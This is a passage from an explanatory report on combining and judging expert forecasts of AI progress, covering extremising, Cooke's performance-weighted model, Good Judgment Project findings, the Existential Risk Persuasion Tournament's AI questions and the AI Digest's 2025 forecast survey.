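Adamczewski recommends quoting two dates instead of one, and showing how widely individual experts differ. The middle half of his pooled sample put the chance of automation at between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions. Some asked about tasks and others about occupations, and some asked for the probability by a given year while others asked for the year matching a given probability.

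On full automation of labour, one large group of respondents has curves near 0% for 2080 and 2100 and another has curves near 100%, with fewer in between. The mean is then a probability that few respondents hold. The median can be unstable. If 51 people on a panel of 101 are certain that machines will do every job by 2080 and the other 50 are certain they won't, the median is 100%. If one of the 51 changes sides, the median drops to 0%, while the mean moves only from 50.5% to 49.5%. Reporting the size of each group would be more informative than reporting either the mean or the median.

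Experts also disagree on other questions. Sarma and colleagues cite a question put to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81%, and another quarter gave 30%. AI researchers may not realise how far apart they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with a typical researcher about when HLMI will arrive, and 44% answered "not much" while only 10% answered "a lot".

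Published charts can add to the false impression of agreement. The AI Impacts charts show a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. This interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers. The interval narrowed in 2023 because more people took part, not because their views had converged. An interval containing 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole chart.

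### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a combined probability away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power a > 1. With a = 2, the 37% from the three experts becomes 26%, because squaring the odds of 0.588 gives about 0.345, and 0.345 / 1.345 is about 0.26.

Extremising can help because each forecaster may hold only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then finds a separate clue that makes an event three times as likely to happen as not. Both say 75%, so all three combining rules give 75%. Someone who had both clues would multiply the odds (3 × 3 = 9, or 9 to 1) and say 90%, which is what extremising with a = 2 gives. But if both people had found the same clue, the right answer would still be 75%, and extremising would make the forecast overconfident.

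Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested combining rules on forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. An extremised geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score, and the best power, a, was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. A power of 2.5 helped less on 847 settled Metaculus questions, where it improved the Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.115 and worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more severely, from 0.370 to 0.386.

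Extremising a whole timeline keeps the median year the same and shrinks both tails. With a = 2, the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 in the 2023 survey would become 1.2%. To justify that change, researchers would need reason to think that respondents hold separate evidence, but people who read the same papers and use the same models probably share much of it. Researchers would also need similar forecasts with known outcomes to choose the value of a, since the best value for geopolitics may be wrong for AI.

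### Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

The rules so far give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating experts "as statistical hypotheses", meaning that the analyst tests each expert's probabilities against data. It works as follows:

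1. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question and for the questions of real interest.
2. The analyst counts how many true values fall below the 5th percentile, between the 5th and 50th, between the 50th and 95th, and above the 95th. For a well-calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
3. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would deviate at least this far from those shares by chance. With N questions, observed shares sᵢ and expected shares pᵢ, the analyst calculates 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) and looks up its p-value in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
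4. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution. Narrower ranges score higher.
5. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The combined forecast is the weighted mean of the experts' distributions.

*Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains that the calibration score is a p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are accurate. With 20 seed questions, two true values should fall outside an expert's 5–95% ranges. If four fall outside, two on each side, and the rest are evenly split around her medians, her score is 0.62. If ten fall outside, five on each side, her score is about 0.0001. Narrower ranges could hardly make up for a difference of that size, so calibration largely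 determines the weights.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) evaluated the model on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them. However, that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weights. A proper test would use the questions of real interest, but their answers rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke split the seed questions, setting the weights on one part and testing them on the other.

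On the held-out questions, the weighted combination was less well calibrated than the equally weighted one but much more informative. With 80% of the seed questions used for training, it scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that multiplies calibration by informativeness. The benefit of weighting therefore depends on how much a user values narrow ranges. Someone planning for rare disasters might prefer the better calibration of equal weights.

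There is stronger evidence that experts differ in quality. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi shuffled answers at random between the members of each panel and found that chance could not produce differences as large as those in the real panels. Cooke developed the model and co-wrote all of these evaluations, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

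### Seed questions for AI timelines

Seed questions for AI would need numerical answers that experts cannot look up when they respond but that analysts can check soon afterwards. They could cover next year's best score on a benchmark, the computing power used for the largest training run, or the price of running a model of a given ability.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 answer will be at least that high. In Cooke's model, any expert whose 95th percentile for 2026 was below 33% would have one true value outside their range. Well-calibrated experts miss occasionally,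 so a single question is weak evidence of anyone's calibration.

AI Impacts already collects some suitable answers. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing give 10%, 50% and 90% dates for tasks such as folding laundry, and an analyst could score those dates as percentiles once machines can do the tasks. But each person in 2023 answered for only four tasks. If two of the four became feasible before a respondent's 10% dates, one before her median date and one after it, she would get a calibration score of about 0.2, which is too high to rule out bad luck. Scoring only the tasks that machines can already do would also be unfair to people who expected long waits.

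The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more questions available because its members answer repeated surveys. Its 2025 report of the same name already divides its sample of the public by accuracy, but Cooke's model would require a score for each expert.

Adding more seed questions would not fix two other problems. The p-value treats the questions as independent, but one unexpectedly good model can raise scores on ten benchmarks at once, so an expert who misses on all ten may have made only one mistake. The weights would also reward skill at predicting AI a year ahead, which may not carry over to forecasts of distant dates.

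## Does forecasting experience make people more accurate?

Experience makes forecasters more accurate when similar questions recur and the answers arrive quickly. It seems to help much less otherwise. In the geopolitical tournament that produced the superforecasters, people who returned for another season were no more accurate than newcomers, while less than an hour of training reduced errors by about a tenth. Knowledge of the subject helped slightly. The people with the best track records were far more accurate than everyone else, although they also worked together in teams.

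### When people learn from experience

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein named two conditions for developing any skill: an environment stable enough for people to learn its patterns, and opportunities to practise. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, apply these conditions to political forecasting. They also apply James Shanteau's 1992 finding that experts tend to do badly when the situation keeps changing, feedback comes late, they have no tested decision aids and they must rely on subjective judgement.

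Weather forecasters are better placed than political analysts to learn from experience. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days, and it rains on 55. If she were well calibrated, the count would usually fall between 61 and 79, so she can tell that she is overconfident. A political analyst who gives five events a 70% chance and sees three happen learns almost nothing about his calibration, and may have waited years for the results. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) cites studies that found good calibration among meteorologists, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, all of whom get many clear results.

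The experts in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) had much less feedback. Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and asked them to estimate how likely various events were up to five years ahead. In 1988, for example, he asked whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. He compared their answers with forecasts from simple rules, such as giving every outcome the same probability or relying on how often similar events had happened before. The experts often struggled to beat these rules, and they did little better in their own specialism than well-informed people from other fields.

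Tetlock found that thinking style made more difference. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas, were less overconfident than "hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big theory. Some experts also resist the feedback they do get. In a 1998 study, Tetlock found that experts who liked to reach conclusions quickly rejected "what if" scenarios that would have proved their theories wrong and accepted those that supported them.

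This contrast does not prove that feedback explains the difference, because politics may be harder to predict than rain. But the tournament's forecasters also predicted politics, and they were well calibrated overall. They received a score when each question closed, after about three months on average. Good calibration is therefore possible in politics, though the short horizon may have helped as much as the feedback.

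Forecasters can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Mellers and colleagues (2015) describe how intelligence analysts become more willing to raise the alarm after critics blame them for missing a threat, as happened after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Analysts blamed for seeing a threat that wasn't there, such as Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, become more reluctant. Neither change makes them better at telling real threats from false ones.

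### What the tournament's experiments found

In its first year, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups to test the effects of training and teamwork. People received training in probabilistic reasoning, training in imagining different scenarios, or no training. Within each of these three conditions, they worked alone, worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, or worked in a team.

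The training took about 45 minutes. The probability version taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. Both versions improved accuracy in the first year, as did teamwork. The project kept the most effective versions for the second year.

The table shows average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. The project used Brier's original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2.

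| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training lowered the first-week score by 9% for people working alone, and working in a team without training lowered it by 17%. The time remaining made an even larger difference, since an untrained person working alone in the last week was about as accurate as a superforecaster in the first week. Even the best forecasters therefore depended heavily on being close to the event, an advantage they don't have when forecasting for 2050.

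The benefits of training lasted through all four years of the tournament. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that trained forecasters had scores 6% to 12% lower (better) than untrained ones each year. They also looked at which of the taught principles people used when explaining their forecasts. Comparing an event with similar past events had the clearest link to accuracy. The lessons on political reasoning, such as considering the preferences of powerful people, had no overall link to accuracy.

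### A season of practice

Chang and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans, who had taken part in an earlier season. The veterans stayed in the same training condition but answered new questions.

| Average Brier score | Newcomers | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2, no training | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Year 2, training | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Year 3, no training | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Year 3, training | 0.32 | 0.33 |

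The veterans had no significant advantage, and in the third year their average scores were slightly worse. This is the most direct evidence on forecasting experience, but the project did not assign people at random to be veterans. Each year it also moved the top 2% into the superforecaster group, which removed the veterans' best members but probably changed their average score by less than 0.01. In the third year, some of the newcomers came from rival teams in the same government programme, so they may have had forecasting experience too.

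The groups were also fairly small, with 46 untrained newcomers and 148 untrained veterans in the second year, so chance could have hidden a benefit of about 0.03, or 7% of the score. One season of practice could therefore have helped about as much as the training did in its weaker years, but a much larger benefit is unlikely.

Chang and colleagues report a benefit from "targeted practice", meaning more forecasts per question, but this mostly measures how often people revise their forecasts as news comes in. The number of different questions a person attempts is closer to the ordinary meaning of practice, and Mellers and colleagues (2015) found no significant link between that number and accuracy. When they scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared. These forecasters seem to have gained from following the news on each question, which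 would help less in a one-off survey about a distant event.

Some results do suggest learning. Scores on an abstract reasoning test correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50, so practice may have helped lower scorers catch up. Chang and colleagues also found that accuracy improved during each season, with or without training. However, forecasts get easier as questions approach their deadlines, so some of that improvement would have happened without any learning.

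### A dispute about what the training improved

Entrants could choose which questions to answer and when. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the first two years of data using statistical models that separate forecasting ability from these choices. After they controlled for the choices, the benefits of training and teamwork shrank, mostly disappeared or reversed, depending on the model. Superforecasters also differed from others in the kinds of choices they made, which makes it harder to say why they did so well.

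Mellers disagrees in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, arguing that knowing which questions to answer, and when, is part of being a good forecaster. She has proposed a joint experiment with her critics in which everyone answers the same questions within the same period.

The original analysis allowed for some of this. It compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question, and the benefits remained after it controlled for the date of the first forecast and the number of updates. But training and teamwork led people to attempt fewer questions in the first year. If training helps partly by teaching people which questions to avoid, controlling for which questions people chose removes a real benefit.

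The critics' measure of ability is probably more relevant to AI timelines. Survey respondents all forecast the same event at about the same time, so they can't gain by picking an easier question or waiting for more news.

### Why a lasting lead supports selection

A forecaster's score depends partly on luck. In the tournament's first year, one question was whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, based on how often such events had happened, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. Then in December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 average for untrained people working alone (lower is better).

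Lucky high scorers tend to fall back towards the average, an effect called regression to the mean. If people's scores in two periods have a correlation of r, a group that was z standard deviations better than average in the first period should be about r × z standard deviations better than average in the second.

In a normal distribution, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If forecasters' scores were all luck, the correlation (r) between one year's scores and the next would be 0, and the top 2% would have no lead the following year. If r were 0.4, which is realistic for some tournaments, they would keep a lead of about one standard deviation. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied a later IARPA tournament and found correlations of 0.36 to 0.40 between people's accuracy on the first 94 questions of a season and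 on the next 94, depending on how they measured accuracy.

The superforecasters showed no sign of falling back toward average accuracy, so their new teams probably helped. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". In the second year, they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question and attempted 95 questions, compared with 1.6 forecasts and 61 questions for people in regular teams. The project put all 60 superforecasters in elite teams, so there were no equally successful people working alone to compare them with.

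Better evidence for lasting individual differences comes from forecasters outside the elite teams. Mellers and colleagues (2015) ranked these forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, by which point each had attempted 15 on average. The study then followed the 100 best and 100 worst over the remaining 174 questions. The gap between the two groups averaged more than half a standard deviation and lasted the full two years.

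Fifteen questions provide too little practice to explain a gap of that size. If practice were the main source of skill and the weaker forecasters still had more to learn, two years of further questions and regular scores should have closed the gap, but they did not. An organiser who wants accurate forecasts would therefore do better to find people who already forecast well than to give everyone another season of practice. The good forecasters may have learnt their skill elsewhere, such as at work or university. Part of the gap probably comes from teamwork and training, since people who had worked in teams or been trained were more likely to be among the best 100.

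### What predicts a person's accuracy

The same study measured how strongly various characteristics correlated with accuracy. The table reverses the signs of the published correlations, so a positive number means the characteristic was associated with better forecasts.

| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
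| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Abstract reasoning test | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge, two tests | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 (not significant) |

A model combining the main predictors had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between people. It would probably do somewhat worse with new forecasters, because the researchers fitted it to the same data they used to test it. All the participants had a degree and many scored highly on the tests, so intelligence and knowledge might matter more in a less selective group. A single question asking people whether they were foxes or hedgehogs did not significantly predict accuracy. This result does not support Tetlock's earlier finding, but one self-rating is a weak test of it.

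Once enough questions have closed, forecasters' past accuracy predicts their future accuracy better than their personal characteristics do. In the later IARPA tournament, Himmelstein and colleagues found that intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, education and other background information explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Education accounted for almost half of that. These measures were useful at the start, but a forecaster's record had become more informative by the time 20 questions had closed.

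That record included both how active and how accurate people were. Until about 40 questions had closed, the best single predictor was the number of forecasts a person had made, probably because it reflected who kept updating. After that, past accuracy was the best predictor. With 80 questions closed, the researchers' best model explained 57% of the differences in accuracy on later questions. It gave more weight to questions that separated strong forecasters from weak ones, and adjusted for forecasts becoming easier near a deadline. A simpler model that compared each person with others on the same question explained 34%.

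AI researchers rarely have 20 scored forecasts, so one alternative is to judge how they explain their reasoning. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade 55,463 written explanations from the first IARPA tournament. They had it check for 60 patterns, such as using statistics from similar past events or oversimplifying a complex situation, and combined the grades into one score.

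This score had a correlation of only 0.19 with accuracy for a single forecast, but 0.51 when averaged over a season of one person's explanations. The previous year's accuracy was still a better guide to a forecaster's skill, and the explanations were more useful for spotting weak forecasters than for finding the best. The method also worked on newer forecasts whose outcomes the language model could not have learnt in training, with a correlation of 0.46 for individual forecasters.

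Human readers judged the explanations in the tournament less reliably than the language model did. On the forecasts that both graded, the human ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with a forecaster's accuracy, compared with 0.50 for the model's ratings. People strongly preferred longer explanations, although length had almost no relationship with accuracy. An expert who writes a detailed case for a date may therefore seem more reliable than the argument warrants.

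The Forecasting Proficiency Test is another attempt to identify skill without waiting for a long track record. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues propose using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability separately from the properties of the questions. This allows comparisons between people who answered different questions.

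### Subject knowledge and academic standing

Knowing more about politics made the tournament's forecasters only slightly more accurate. Academic standing may matter even less. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how hard online workers would try at a simple typing task under 15 different incentives. Academics who were more senior, more cited or more experienced with this type of experiment were no more accurate than the others.

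The academics as a group predicted the workers' effort more accurately than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. The average of the academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. These results suggest that choosing AI researchers by rank or citations may not improve a panel much, although forecasting an experiment is very different from forecasting decades of technical progress.

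It is harder to test whether expertise improves long-range forecasts. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose rare, slow-developing events to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate. Specialists predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons more accurately than generalists did, but they were no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster over time on the topic where expertise gave no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

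So knowledge of a subject can help with forecasts over decades, but only for some subjects. The study did not compare people by forecasting experience or select them by track record, so it cannot show whether superforecasters would keep their lead over 25 years. Few countries acquired nuclear weapons in that time, so the specialists' advantage depended on a small number of events. AI may also be harder to forecast over decades than the topics the researchers chose, because it changes quickly and there are no earlier cases of HLMI to learn from.

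### Have superforecasters beaten the experts?

A popular claim is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. It comes from comparing two sets of forecasts on the same questions in 2013–14. US intelligence analysts traded in a prediction market on what they thought would happen, and the market's prices served as their forecast. Those prices had an average Brier score of 0.23, where lower is more accurate. The Good Judgment Project's best combined forecast had an average score of 0.15, about 35% lower.

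This does not show that individual superforecasters were better than individual analysts. The winning forecast also included thousands of ordinary forecasters, and the project combined everyone's answers using a formula it had developed to win the tournament. When the project used its own prediction market instead, the result was much closer to that of the analysts' market, so much of the 35% may have come from the method of combining forecasts. The analysts' market also covered many countries and topics, so the analysts often had to forecast outside their specialism.

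Another difference may have favoured the analysts. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) points out that they had volunteered, and were a small part of the intelligence workforce. People who enjoy forecasting and are good at it may have been more likely to join. Participants also received clear feedback on their accuracy, which analysts don't normally get from writing reports. If these differences improved their forecasts, typical analysts would have done worse than those in the market.

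Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the wider research in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. They found good evidence that top forecasters beat the public and simple models, but surprisingly little that they beat experts. Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, replied that it has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts from 2013–14. It admitted that imprecise wording on its website had added to the confusion, and said it had corrected it.

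Experts can also do well under good conditions. David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied Canadian intelligence analysts, who were accountable for their forecasts and mostly predicted events less than a year away. The analysts were well calibrated, and their Brier scores were similar to those of the Good Judgment Project's best teams over similar periods. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the result gives little reason to assume that generalists with good track records will beat specialists.

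For machine learning, Leech and Yagudin suggest looking for people who have both professional knowledge and forecasting skill. There may not be many such people. An organiser could find them by asking AI researchers to forecast 20 or more short-term questions and selecting those with the best scores, but this would test their accuracy only over months.

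## Who has been more accurate about AI so far?

Domain experts have so far been more accurate than superforecasters on short-term AI questions that both groups answered, but both expected much slower progress than occurred. Most of this evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. In a later survey, people who follow AI closely forecast several benchmark scores well but badly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

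### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They forecast 172 questions related to threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

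The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of a normal distribution. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

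The results were different for the four AI questions. Three were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result, and the Brier score for that probability if each result is treated as a yes-or-no event.

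| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The experts did better on all four, but someone who answered 50% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than either group's. The Brier scores are only a rough guide, because the benchmark questions were about how high the top benchmark score would go rather than whether it would pass a particular mark.

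### How the groups could be level overall

These four questions are only about a tenth of the 38, so a clear lead on them has little effect on the overall result. Adding up the Brier scores in the table puts the experts ahead by 0.94. Superforecasters could cancel that lead by doing 0.028 better on each of the other 34 questions. This is the difference between giving a 5% chance and a 17.5% chance to something that does not happen. Many of the tournament's questions did concern unlikely events that never happened, so a habit of giving low probabilities would have paid off. (The institute measured the gap between groups in standard deviations, so this calculation only illustrates how the two results can fit together.)

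Superforecasters also came closer on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

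In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI, where change came quickly, and less accurate on climate technology, where it did not. The experts may have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own subject. The difference matters when choosing a panel, because specialists who did better only because they were optimistic would lose their advantage if AI progress slowed.

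The tournament's other specialists could help distinguish between these explanations. Climate scientists and biologists may be optimistic about their own technologies, but they have no special knowledge of AI. Knowledge of AI probably mattered little if they forecast the AI benchmarks about as well as the AI experts did, and probably mattered more if they did no better than superforecasters.

The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they look, because they are not independent. A general improvement in language models would raise scores on all three benchmarks and help with Olympiad problems too. The experts gave each result a probability between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts by only between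 about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

### Simple rules and group medians

The institute also found that educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, did better than the individual participants.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slowly changing quantities, and AI benchmarks are neither. Assuming no change would have meant predicting no Olympiad gold medal and no rise in the MATH score, so that rule's good result must come from other subjects. Extending a trend is harder to beat on AI questions, because benchmark scores often rise for several years in a row. A panel that cannot beat it adds little to a short-range forecast.

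Combining the forecasts helped much more than choosing between the groups. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation. But pooling cannot correct an error that almost everyone shares. Experts and superforecasters both gave the Olympiad result less than a 10% chance, so any reasonable average of their forecasts would also have been far too low.

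The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term dangers to believe. It divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters did not lean towards either the worried or the unworried side, and the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

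One possible reason is that the skills needed to forecast two or three years ahead are largely unrelated to those needed to forecast for 2100. Another is that 38 questions did not measure skill well. Himmelstein and colleagues found that after 20 closed questions, a person's record was more informative than their background. But when nearly everyone gives an event a low probability and it does not happen, the scores hardly separate good forecasters from bad ones.

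More of the tournament's questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The two groups will have almost the same Brier score if he does not say so, and both will score badly if he does.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The next large set of scored forecasts comes from people who were already following AI closely. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. The survey's 421 respondents forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

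The respondents are a poor guide to how AI researchers in general would have done. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and the AI Digest's newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the combined forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

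Respondents could also add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column of the table shows how many of these ranges contained it.

| Question | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
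| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

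Epoch AI concludes that the median forecasts were mostly right about benchmarks, except on Cybench. This is a little generous, because Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its analysis, which made the median OSWorld forecast almost 13 points too low instead of 6. Still, all five forecasts were right that there would be large improvements, and the errors went in both directions.

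### Why some forecasts missed

Part of the Cybench error came from the survey itself. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, which from the correct starting point would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the 20-point error. Epoch AI also read the respondents' explanations and found that many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

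SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark where the median forecast was clearly too high. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty problems were to blame, since other analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of them. OpenAI found more faults in an audit published in February 2026 and reported by The Decoder. The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, selected from those that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, enough to keep a very capable model near 84% unless it had seen the expected answers in training. The respondents may therefore have judged the models' programming ability more accurately than the error in their forecast suggests.

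The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it combined two groups whose errors offset each other. OpenAI announced its o3 model halfway through the survey, with a reported score far above the previous record. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. If the announcement had come a few weeks earlier or later, the overall median would probably have been less accurate, even with equally skilled forecasters.

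RE-Bench leaves some doubt about the result. The final score of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher, in which case the median forecast of 1.1 was too low.

Forecasters did worst on revenue, with a median about half the true figure. Epoch AI considers several explanations. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's share of it came from August 2024. The three companies' real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Tripling even the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is far too low. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue (the latest monthly rate multiplied by 12) with the total for the year, but only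 two of the 33 written explanations clearly did so.

### When one disputed question decides the score

The survey also included yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the company rates its models' dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. The median forecast was a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomous behaviour rating would do the same, and both ratings did rise to medium. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons would rise to high.

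The organisers gave different accounts of whether this last event happened. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework and changed how it tracks these weapons. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that this made the question impossible to settle. The AI Digest later settled it as "yes" in an analysis written with Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The forecasters' measured accuracy depends on how the weapons question is settled. On the cybersecurity and autonomy questions alone, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.14, much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Adding the weapons question as a "yes" raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

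### Were people with short timelines better forecasters?

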